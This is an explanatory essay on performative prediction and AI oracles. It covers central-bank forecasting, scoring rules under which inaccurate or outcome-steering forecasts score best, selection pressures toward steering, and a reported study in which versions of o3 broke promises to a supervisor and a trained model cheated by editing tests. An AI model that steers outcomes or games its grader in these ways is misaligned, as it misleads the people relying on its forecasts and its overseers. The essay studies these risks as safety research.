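The bank needs to vary its policy more, in ways that people foresee. In Sargent's model, if the foreseen changes in inflation had nine times the variance of the bank's accidental misses, the fitted slope would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05. The bank would then choose inflation of about a quarter of a percent, close to the best policy. An unusual run of shocks can also weaken the apparent trade-off by chance. The bank then lowers inflation, which weakens the apparent trade-off further. But once inflation is steady and low, most of the remaining variation comes from accidental misses again, so the false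 trade-off reappears in the data and inflation drifts back up. Sargent wrote that we should be worried if this is a good description of how the United States brought down inflation in the 1980s.

Self-confirming errors are certainly possible, but there is reason to doubt that one caused the inflation of the 1970s. When Heetaik Chung and Sargent each fitted models of this kind to American data in the 1990s, the simulated Federal Reserve learned from its mistakes too quickly and would have given up on the trade-off by the early 1970s. A 2006 version by Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha matched the path of inflation much better, but the beliefs it attributed to the Federal Reserve produced poor forecasts of unemployment.

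Timothy Cogley and Sargent tried a different explanation in 2005. They simulated a government that began in 1960 with 98 percent confidence in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and 1 percent in each of two rival models. One of the rivals was Lucas's, under which the best inflation target was zero. By the early 1970s the data had raised the probability of Lucas's model to nearly 100 percent, yet high inflation was still the best policy by the government's calculations. The other two models predicted such large losses from an immediate move to zero that even a tiny chance they were right outweighed the case for Lucas's policy. Low inflation became the best choice only in the mid-1980s, after new data had made those predictions less extreme. An oracle that averages over many theories could likewise be nearly certain of the right one and still give advice that depends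 on a wrong one.

A warning attached to the advice may not help. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published the American version of the Phillips curve, and historians have often blamed it for persuading policymakers that they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But Sargent quotes passages in which Samuelson and Solow said plainly that the curve might change shape, and that policymakers' actions over the next few years could shift it.

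### Steering by someone else's forecast

In the early 1990s some economists suggested that central banks could avoid the arguments over models by responding to whichever indicators best predicted inflation, such as commodity prices or interest rates. *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Woodford 1994) tested the idea on an extreme case. If good forecasts were all that mattered, the central bank could simply respond to the forecasts that private economists publish.

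Suppose a forecaster can see the shocks that are about to push up inflation, and the central bank can see only the forecast. Measuring everything in points above target,

inflation = shock − response

response = k × forecast.

The number k is how strongly the bank responds. A forecaster who wants to be right has to allow for the response, so the forecast must equal the shock minus k times the forecast. This gives

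forecast = shock / (1 + k).

With k = 9, a shock of 5 points leads to a forecast of 0.5. The bank offsets 4.5 points of the shock, so inflation comes out at 0.5 and the forecast is correct.

The bank would like to remove the last half point as well. It knows that the forecast is always a tenth of the shock, so it raises k to 10 to offset the whole shock. But a correct forecast is then an eleventh of the shock, so k should have been 11, and every further increase falls short in the same way. If the bank did offset every shock completely, the correct forecast would always be zero, and the bank would have nothing to respond to.

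The bank can get as close to zero as it likes by making k very large, but this makes the forecast dangerously powerful.

| k | Correct forecast after a shock of 5 | Change in inflation if the forecast is 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 99 | 0.05 | −9.9 |

Woodford observed that a bank with a very large k gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy and relies on the forecaster having no reason to use that power. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no such reason here, because a deliberately false forecast would miss by a wide margin, but an honest mistake would do as much damage.

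Woodford thought the problem was more than a quirk of the model. He compared it to a well-known argument that traders can't profit from private information because prices would reveal it. In practice prices reveal it only partly, so traders do profit. But he thought partial disclosure would not solve the central bank's problem, because the proposal works only if forecasters publish exactly what they think.

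Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, extended the argument to a more realistic economy, where prices adjust slowly and shocks affect both supply and demand. They found that if a central bank tries to hold private forecasts exactly at its target, there is typically no outcome in which everyone's expectations are correct. Policies that come close to doing so are likely to work badly. Other rules based on forecasts are especially prone to the opposite problem, where several outcomes are possible and nothing in the economy determines which one occurs.

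In an example from Woodford's earlier paper, the central bank increases the money supply whenever the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates suggests that people need more money. But expected inflation can produce the same gap, and the bank then supplies the money that makes the inflation happen. The economy has only one stable path if the bank responds mildly, but a great many if the response exceeds a certain strength. On some of these paths, prices and output swing with random events that have no other connection to the economy.

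Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts can be useful to a central bank, but that the bank ultimately needs its own structural model. In the example, the bank could offset the whole shock if it could see the 5 points itself. It could also ask the forecaster what inflation would be if the bank did nothing. The answer would be 5, but nobody could check it against actual inflation, because the bank would have acted on it.

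Strong policy can also discourage forecasters from doing research. Suppose the bank has its own information and already offsets 90 percent of every shock. A forecaster who does no research and always predicts zero is off by only half a point after a shock of 5, so learning about the shock is hardly worth the effort. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2024) finds plausible conditions under which a forecaster gathers little or no private information and relies on what the public already knows. The forecaster does less research when intervention is stronger or the policymaker is better informed.

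A 2023 post on Econlib, an economics website, argues that economists should be expected to be worse at forecasting now than they were 120 years ago, because the United States then had no central bank trying to prevent the recessions they predicted.

### When everyone reads the same forecast

Firms and investors also read forecasts, and they have information of their own. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked whether a public forecast always helps them. In their model, people gain from making decisions that suit the true state of the economy, and also from staying close to what others do. An investor, for example, cares both what a share is worth and what other investors will think it is worth. Staying close to others adds nothing to overall welfare, because each person's gain from it comes at others' expense.

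Each person sees the public forecast and a private estimate. Morris and Shin showed that everyone will choose

action = (α × public forecast + (1 − r) × β × private estimate) / (α + (1 − r) × β).

Here α and β are the *precisions* of the public forecast and the private estimate, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the error, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. If the two sources are equally precise, someone who cared only about the truth would give each a weight of 0.5. With r = 0.75, people give the public forecast a weight of 0.8, because it is also the best guide to what others will do. They are acting rationally, but if the forecast is a point too high, their actions are on average 0.8 points too high instead of 0.5.

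A more precise public forecast can therefore leave people worse off. The table uses their model with r = 0.75 and an error variance of 1 for each private estimate.

| Variance of the public forecast's error | Average squared error of people's actions |
|---|---|
| No public forecast | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 |

Morris and Shin linked this to real decisions about publishing statistics. Australia, for instance, switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

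Many readers took the paper as a case for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports the opposite conclusion. More precise public information does harm only if people care more about matching others than about the truth, and if the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of a single person's private error. Eight is the minimum threshold, and it is higher for most values of r. Central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any individual does, and a study by Christina and David Romer found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

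In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong welcomed Svensson's reply for raising the question of how large the effect is in practice. They also gave an example in which the errors in public and private information partly coincide. Svensson found that publishing still helps in that case, using numbers he considered sensible.

Svensson's argument seems right within its model, and should be even stronger for an oracle much more accurate than its readers. But the model takes people's private information as given, and a trusted oracle would give people a strong reason to stop doing their own research. If the public forecast is only as precise as a private estimate, publishing it lowers the average squared error from 1.00 to 0.68. If people then stop doing research and rely on the forecast instead, the error goes back up to 1.00, and everyone makes the same error.

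James and Lawler (2007) added a central bank that also uses its information to set policy. In their version of the model, publishing what the bank knows is always undesirable. A plausible reason is that the bank can already use its information through policy, so publishing it mainly adds the overreaction. This suggests that a central bank might do better to consult an oracle privately than to publish its answers, though people could not then check what the bank had been told.

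### What central banks publish

A central bank's inflation forecast depends on the interest rates it assumes, and the bank sets those rates itself. Suppose a bank expects inflation next year to be 3 percentage points above target if it does nothing, and each point it adds to interest rates lowers inflation by one point. Financial markets expect it to raise rates by 2 points, but it plans to raise them by 3. Central banks have used three different assumptions about interest rates in their forecasts.

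| Assumed interest rates | Rise in rates | Forecast of inflation above target |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 3 |
| What markets expect | 2 | 1 |
| The bank's own plan | 3 | 0 |

The forecast that assumes unchanged rates shows the danger, but the bank does not intend to let that forecast come true. Keeping rates unchanged for several years would also depart radically from normal policy, as in Leeper and Zha's example.

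The forecast based on market expectations implies that traders expect too small a rise. If they realize this, they will start to expect a rise of 3 points, and the forecast will be out of date as soon as they have read it. The Bank of England has given this version the most prominence since 2004.

A forecast based on the bank's plan is a fixed point, as long as people believe the plan. New Zealand's central bank has published such a plan since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* discusses these three banks and the Bank of England as leading examples of policy built around published forecasts. As in the circular case, people can't infer the size of the shock from a forecast of zero, but here the bank also publishes its planned interest rates, which show how much inflation it expects to offset. The bank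 can do this because it studies the shocks with its own models instead of inferring them from someone else's forecast. The drawback is that people may treat the plan as a promise.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after it failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022. He recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on its central forecast based on market interest rates, drop the "fan charts" that showed the uncertainty around it, and publish alternative scenarios. He left open whether the Bank should publish its own planned path for interest rates, which he regarded as a much bigger step. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. In November 2025 it also began publishing a statement from each of the nine members of its policy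 committee explaining their vote. These statements give readers some idea of how each member might respond if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

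## Does rewarding accuracy give an oracle a reason to steer?

Developers usually train an AI forecaster by scoring its predictions against what happened and adjusting it to score better. Proper scoring rules guarantee that honesty is the best strategy only when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. When it does, the forecaster can score best by giving a number it expects to be wrong, as with the biased coin.

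### Why certainty pays

An honest forecaster scores better when the event is easier to predict. Someone who correctly puts the chance of rain at 50 percent expects a squared penalty of 0.25, and someone who correctly puts it at 90 percent expects 0.09. A forecaster in a desert will therefore score better than an equally good one in London. This is harmless because neither can change the weather.

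If p is the announced probability and q is the chance that follows, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error, but a forecaster whose forecasts influence the event can also make the event less uncertain. It may score better by accepting some error to do so.

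Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007, which says that every strictly proper rule corresponds to a curve G that bends upwards. The height G(p) is the expected score from announcing p when p is correct. If the chance is really q, the expected score is

G(p) + (slope of G at p) × (q − p).

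This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The curve lies above all these lines, so announcing q is best. But because the curve bends upwards, it is highest at one of its ends, where the event is certain to happen or certain not to. Flattening the curve would remove the reward for certainty, but also the reward for honesty.

### When 15 percent scores better than the truth

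Suppose lenders read an oracle's forecast of whether a company will default on its debts this year. A high forecast leads them to charge the company more, so

chance of default = 0.21 + 0.3 × forecast.

The only fixed point is 30 percent. The table shows the expected penalty for this forecast and three others.

| Forecast | Chance of default | Penalty from uncertainty | Penalty from error | Total |
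|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.044 | 0.210 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 0.190 | 0.011 | 0.201 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 45% | 34.5% | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.237 |

A forecast of 15 percent scores best, although the company then has a 25.5 percent chance of defaulting. Understating the risk makes lenders more generous, which makes default less likely and the result easier to predict. Even a forecast of 0 percent scores as well as the correct forecast of 30 percent. On the scale that Oesterheld and colleagues use, where the score is 1 minus twice the penalty, the correct forecast scores 0.580 and the 15 percent forecast scores 0.598.

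In this case steering misleads the lenders but helps the company. It would hurt a weaker company. If that company's chance of default were 0.49 + 0.3 × forecast, a forecast of 70 percent would be correct, but a forecast of 85 percent would score best and would raise the chance of default from 70 to 74.5 percent.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performance into learning and steering. Learning means doing well on the data that the current model produces, and steering is the new model's gain or loss from changing those data. If the oracle currently announces 30 percent, it has nothing more to gain from learning, because 30 percent is already the best forecast for a company with a 30 percent chance of default. Switching to 15 percent would raise the penalty on the current data from 0.210 to 0.2325, but it would also make default less likely, which lowers the penalty by 0.0315 to 0.201.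 The whole improvement comes from steering, although anyone who watched only the average penalty would think the oracle had become better at forecasting.

### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast can score better than an accurate one. For any probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent, they can construct a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability, yet a different forecast scores better. This can happen even if changing the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

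If every forecast made itself exactly true, an oracle would get the best score by announcing 0 or 100 percent. Suppose instead that the influence is slightly weaker, and the chance of default is 0.03 + 0.9 × forecast. The only correct forecast is then 30 percent, which has an expected penalty of 0.21. Announcing 0 percent leads to a 3 percent chance of default and an expected penalty of only 0.03.

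They also proved that correct forecasts are almost never the best-scoring ones. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a broad enough range, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent. A small step away from a fixed point adds almost no error, because the penalty squares the error, but it changes the outcome's uncertainty in proportion to the step. A small step that makes the outcome more certain therefore improves the expected score, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point is exactly 50 percent.

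The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. Under the squared penalty, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

forecast − resulting chance = influence × (forecast − 0.5),

unless it is 0 or 100 percent. The influence is the slope of the reaction function, which is 0.3 for the company. The forecast of 15 percent is therefore too low by 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 points. No forecast is more than 50 points away from 50 percent, so the error can't exceed half the influence, which is 15 points here. It can reach that limit. If the chance of default were 0.15 + 0.3 × forecast, the best-scoring forecast would be 0 percent, and the company would still default 15 percent of the time.

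For any proper scoring rule with a smooth curve G, the error is at most the influence times the steepness of G, divided by how sharply G bends. Developers usually train language models on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Under this score, the error is at most about 22 percent of the influence, or just under 7 points for the company. The best-scoring forecast is about 20.5 percent, and the chance of default is then about 27 percent. A forecast of 0 percent would be a terrible choice, because the penalty is infinite if the company defaults.

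Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the squared penalty with straight-line reaction functions. For yes-or-no events, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit when the influence was 0.5 or less. With stronger influence the errors shrank, because almost any forecast comes close to making itself true. In the example with an influence of 0.9, the forecast of 0 percent is only 3 points off, but it is 30 points away from the only correct forecast. An oracle with strong influence can therefore have a good accuracy record while steering heavily. If several forecasts would come true, as in the bank run, it can steer without any error.

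They also tried events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reaction functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as forecasting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common in these simulations, but real reactions are unlikely to follow straight lines, and a real forecaster would not know them exactly.

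### Changing how the forecaster is paid

For a yes-or-no event, a scoring rule can keep the error as small as its designer wants. Oesterheld and colleagues make the curve G grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(Kp), so that its curvature is always large relative to its slope. The error is then at most the influence divided by K. Keeping the error below one point in the default example requires a K of 30.

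But a rule like this rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 30, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 150 times as much when the true chance is 67 percent as when it is 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other, and that an AI trained this way might forecast poorly where the stakes are low. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

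With three possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength. An oracle predicting whether the company would repay in full, negotiate a settlement or default would face this limit. When the prediction's influence is small, the lowest error bound that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, reached a similar negative result for the standard scoring rules. One of their remedies drops the penalty for uncertainty and scores only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the chances it produces. Suppose two similar companies receive the same forecast p and respond to it independently. Each result y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance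 of default once the forecast is given. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is, on average, exactly (p − q)². The average penalty is zero for a forecast of 30 percent and 0.011 for a forecast of 15 percent, so the honest forecast again has the lower penalty. Like the methods for measuring a forecast's effect, this remedy suits lenders and hospitals better than public forecasts of a single event.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tried a different remedy, an auditor who may catch and fine a forecaster for misreporting. The auditor is more likely to notice larger misreports. Adding fines to a proper scoring rule brings the forecast closer to the truth but not all the way. In the default example, an expected fine equal to the squared distance from 30 percent would raise the best-scoring forecast from 15 to 25.7 percent, and a fine five times as large would raise it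 to 28.9 percent. Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and relying entirely on the fine. The forecaster then gains nothing from making the event more certain and does best by reporting honestly.

Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm, and that the formula for the fine assumes knowledge of the true probability. An auditor who knew that probability would have little need for the forecaster. Chan's standard of honesty is also questionable, because it uses the probability before anyone publishes a forecast. In one of Chan's models, which has something like Simon's underdog effect, a candidate's chance of winning would drop from 80 percent to about 69 percent once a newspaper printed "80 percent". The auditor would then be enforcing a forecast that became wrong when it was published.

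### The forecast that withholds care

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. As in the traffic example, no forecast can be correct. A forecast above 70 percent triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 70 percent or less leaves the risk at 90 percent.

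The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care. Under this forecast, 90 of every 100 such patients die, compared with 20 if the forecast were slightly higher.

| Forecast | Extra care | Chance of death | Penalty from uncertainty | Penalty from error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

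Part of the difference exists because a death rate of 90 percent is more predictable than one of 20 percent, but most of it comes from the hospital's threshold. A forecast near 70 percent is about 20 points off if patients go without care and about 50 points off if they receive it. The score doesn't account for whether patients live, so a forecast near the threshold that saves lives is penalized more than one that doesn't.

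Hudson notes that ordinary training would not settle on 70 percent, even though that forecast scores best. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces a model's errors in many small steps, and each step treats the death rate as unaffected by the forecast. While patients go without extra care, these steps push the forecast up towards 90 percent. Once it passes 70 and patients start to receive care, the steps push it back down. The forecast fluctuates around the threshold, and some patients get the care they need.

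### Training that ignores the effect of the forecast

The same thing happens with the company. If an oracle announces 15 percent and 25.5 percent of such companies default, a training step compares the two numbers and raises the forecast, without accounting for the defaults that the low forecast prevented. If the developers retrain the oracle completely on each new set of results, its forecasts rise from 15 percent to 25.5, then 28.7, then 29.6, and settle at 30 percent.

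A training process could find the 15 percent forecast only if it accounted for the forecast's effect on defaults. Programmers can explicitly exclude that effect with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat some quantity, here the chance of default, as fixed when working out how to adjust the model.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods with this feature lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. These methods include repeated retraining, gradient descent, and a prediction market in which each trader has only a small share. No trader in that market can move the outcome much, so each does best by trading on what they believe. If there are several fixed points, the one these methods reach depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, not on which one scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way could be safer. Retraining may still never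 settle unless people's reactions are weak enough, as in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues.

Developers can also train an oracle entirely on past events, which no new forecast can change. Steering then never improves a training score, but it never lowers one either, so developers can't tell from training what the oracle will do once people start reading its answers.

### Four ways that steering could still arise

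Hudson lists four ways a model could come to steer even if nobody designs its training to reward steering. In one, the model searches among possible forecasts and chooses the one with the best expected score, which its designers might build it to do or it might learn to do. If such a model understood how lenders react, it would find the forecast of 15 percent even though no training step had ever pushed it toward that forecast.

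Selection can also favour steering. Suppose a bank tries ten oracles for a year and keeps the one with the best record. If one happens to understate the risk of default for sound companies, it can outscore the honest ones, and the bank will keep it without knowing why it did so well. Hudson mentions two such pressures: economic competition and training methods that copy the most successful models.

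A third possibility is that a model trained only on past events generalises in an unintended way. It might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer scores best. For past events the two habits produce the same forecasts, so training cannot distinguish between them. They produce different forecasts when the model knows its answer can affect the result.

Finally, developers may one day build powerful models without gradient descent, and what we know about gradient descent would then give us no reassurance about those models.

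### Early experiments with selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection on very small models. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. A model could therefore lower its future errors by making a bad prediction now.

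Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to use this opportunity and kept predicting values near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad prediction. The measure of accuracy had not changed, but copies that happened to make the next round easier were more accurate over time, so the selection step spread them.

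Selection wasn't always necessary. In another test, a model repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the model to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should not have cooperated. But with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, it still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The model usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it also tended to receive the reward for having cooperated before, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current move. Setting a system to maximise only immediate reward may therefore not be enough to prevent steering.

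They also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved sooner, but the recommender also changed users' interests faster and by more. They tried moving the models between separate copies of the simulated world so that no model would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

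### Do current models pursue the score itself?

The concern about generalisation has become easier to study with large language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measures *reward-seeking*, defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is usually the automated process that scores the model's answers.

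Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewarded one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. It would be evidence of reward-seeking if each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader rewarded, even though it believed users preferred the other.

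They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it gets. None of the versions had received safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership than earlier versions did. When the researchers set users against leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

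In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A model's good behaviour in a test can therefore depend on what it thinks the test rewards.

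The method also gave the expected results on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run, and that most of their tasks were short and simple. The versions of o3 they studied also lacked the safety training that released models normally receive. More importantly for oracles, the study involved no forecasting, so none of the models could change an event by predicting it. The results therefore don't show that o3 or any other model would steer outcomes to improve its accuracy.

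The study does make Hudson's third possibility more plausible, since it suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the score itself. To steer as an oracle, a model would also have to believe that its score depends on events its answers can influence, and predict people's reactions well enough to raise its score by influencing them. Developers could avoid giving the oracle that belief by training it only on past events, but a reward-seeking model might still expect someone to score its answers after release. Bengio and colleagues want to go further and remove from training every signal that depends on the effects of the answers.

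A more direct test would apply the same method to forecasts. Researchers could make one copy of an oracle believe that the grader rewards a low squared penalty, and another believe that it rewards a forecast that stays correct after publication. They could then ask both copies about the company whose lenders read the answer. An oracle that reports what it believes would say 30 percent in both cases, but a reward-seeking one would say 15 percent when it believed that only the penalty counted.

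## Who chooses when several answers would make themselves true?

An oracle that gives only correct forecasts may still have several to choose from. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper's forecast comes true if it prints 10, 60 or 90 percent. An honest newspaper can't print any other number, but its choice among these three still affects whether the bank is fairly safe or will probably fail.

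Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The table uses the same scale as before, where the score is 1 minus twice the squared penalty.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent score equally because a bank that will probably survive is as easy to predict as one that will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between two others scores worse than at least one of them, so the middle forecast can never score best.

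Another scoring rule might break the tie, but only arbitrarily. Under the exponential rule from the previous section, which keeps misreporting small, honest forecasts score better the higher the announced probability. If the editor asks for the chance that the bank will fail, the 90 percent forecast scores best, and announcing it makes a run likely. If the editor asks for the chance that the bank will survive, the forecast that makes survival likely scores best. The squared penalty also breaks the tie if the oracle is willing to misreport, because the oracle then scores best by announcing 100 percent, which makes the actual chance of a run about 95 percent.

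### How economists narrowed down their equilibria

Muth's crop market had only one price that would come true if farmers expected it, but many economic models have several. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja review the problem in *Learning in Macroeconomics*, an entry for a dictionary of economics.

Some of these equilibria depend on what economists call a *sunspot*, an event that matters only because people think it does. Suppose a quirk in the newspaper's AI makes it print 90 percent after a rainy weekend and 10 percent after a dry one. Both forecasts come true, and anyone who checked the records would find that rain predicts bank runs in that town. People can even learn such a belief from experience. *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Woodford, 1990) describes a learning rule that can take an economy to a sunspot equilibrium even if nobody believed at first that the sunspot made much difference.

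To decide which equilibria are plausible, Evans and Honkapohja ask whether people who learn from their errors would end up there. Their test is called *expectational stability*. Write T(φ) for what happens when people use the forecast φ. An equilibrium, which is a fixed point of T, is stable if forecasts that start close to it return to it when they follow

rate of change of φ = T(φ) − φ.

This means people raise forecasts that were too low and lower forecasts that were too high. When the forecast is a single number, the equilibrium is stable if the reaction function's slope at that point is below 1. The crop market with the strong reaction meets this condition because its slope is −1.5, and the forecaster who averaged past prices did find the right price there.

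In the bank example, the slopes at 10, 60 and 90 percent are about 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6, so only the 60 percent forecast fails the test. If a newspaper first forecasts 59 percent and keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast will drift down to 10 percent, or up to 90 if it starts at 61.

Sometimes the only equilibrium that passes the test is a desirable one. Evans and Honkapohja give the example of a government that pays for its spending by printing money. In the model, expectations would be correct at either a low or a high rate of inflation, but only the low rate is stable.

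But this is luck, because the equation for φ contains only forecasts and outcomes. It can be used to find where errors die out, but not whether people would want the resulting outcome. In *Expectations, stagnation, and fiscal policy*, Evans, Honkapohja and Mitra studied a model in which the outcome that policymakers aim for is stable only against small disturbances. Severe pessimism can trap the economy in stagnation, with falling output and inflation, and the government may need a large fiscal stimulus to get it out.

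Economists therefore often rely on policy to remove the bad equilibrium. If the central bank promises to lend a sound bank all the cash it needs, a forecast of 90 percent no longer makes itself true. The promise works by changing the reaction function, which an oracle that only answers questions cannot do.

### Correct answers that nobody would choose

Rubi and Johannes describe the same gap for a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. Ideally the oracle would pick the prediction that is better for humanity, but someone would then have to specify what is better. This is the "outer alignment" problem of giving an AI the right objective, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

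An oracle that ignores its own influence may still settle on one of several self-fulfilling answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that a capable oracle could find, in the world it is predicting, a copy of itself making the same prediction. In predicting what the copy will say, it might reach a fixed point, a prediction that stays accurate when people act on it, without recognising the copy as itself. Nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach. Rubi and Johannes think this could still be safer than an oracle that picks fixed points to serve some objective.

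Even when only one forecast would be correct, that forecast can be bad. In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. The donor asks you to predict the gift, then tears up the cheque and gives £1 less than you predicted. The only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predicted, up to the limit, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The result would be the same if the donor changed the gift by only a penny, whatever the amount of the original cheque. So the only correct forecast may be far from what would have happened without a forecast.

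Relaxing the standard of accuracy leaves more answers to choose from. If a prediction within £1 counts as correct, every amount from zero to £2 million is correct.

Armstrong accepts that real donors rarely behave like this, and that most forecasts change behaviour only a little. He worries more about forecasts that prompt people to try something new. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI answers $10 million, the owner might cancel every project except the one huge gamble that could earn that much.

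The first story is easy to believe because it needs only a trusted AI and a discouraged owner. The second also needs the gamble to be good enough to justify the forecast. Armstrong fears that an AI could learn such tricks gradually, by always choosing the most self-confirming of its ordinary forecasts.

For an oracle to choose the better fixed point, somebody has to put values into it. If nobody does, the choice is left to accidents of training or to the system itself, which could learn to use it for its own purposes. A coin toss would avoid both problems, but the oracle would then predict 90 percent half the time, when 10 percent would have been just as correct.

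### Reporting a set of probabilities

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes letting the oracle report several probabilities at once, so that it doesn't have to choose among the answers. Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people, since that is why people consult oracles.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance of success is 0.4, which Heitzig calls the baseline. If it announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance becomes the number announced, though 0.8 is unstable, like the 60 percent forecast for the bank.

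Suppose the oracle may announce any set of numbers, such as "0.1 or 0.9" or "anything from 0.2 to 0.5". It needs an estimate of what the chance of success would become after each possible announcement. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards the baseline:

chance = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Here m is the middle of the announced range, w is its width, and g(m) is the chance that would result if the oracle announced only m.

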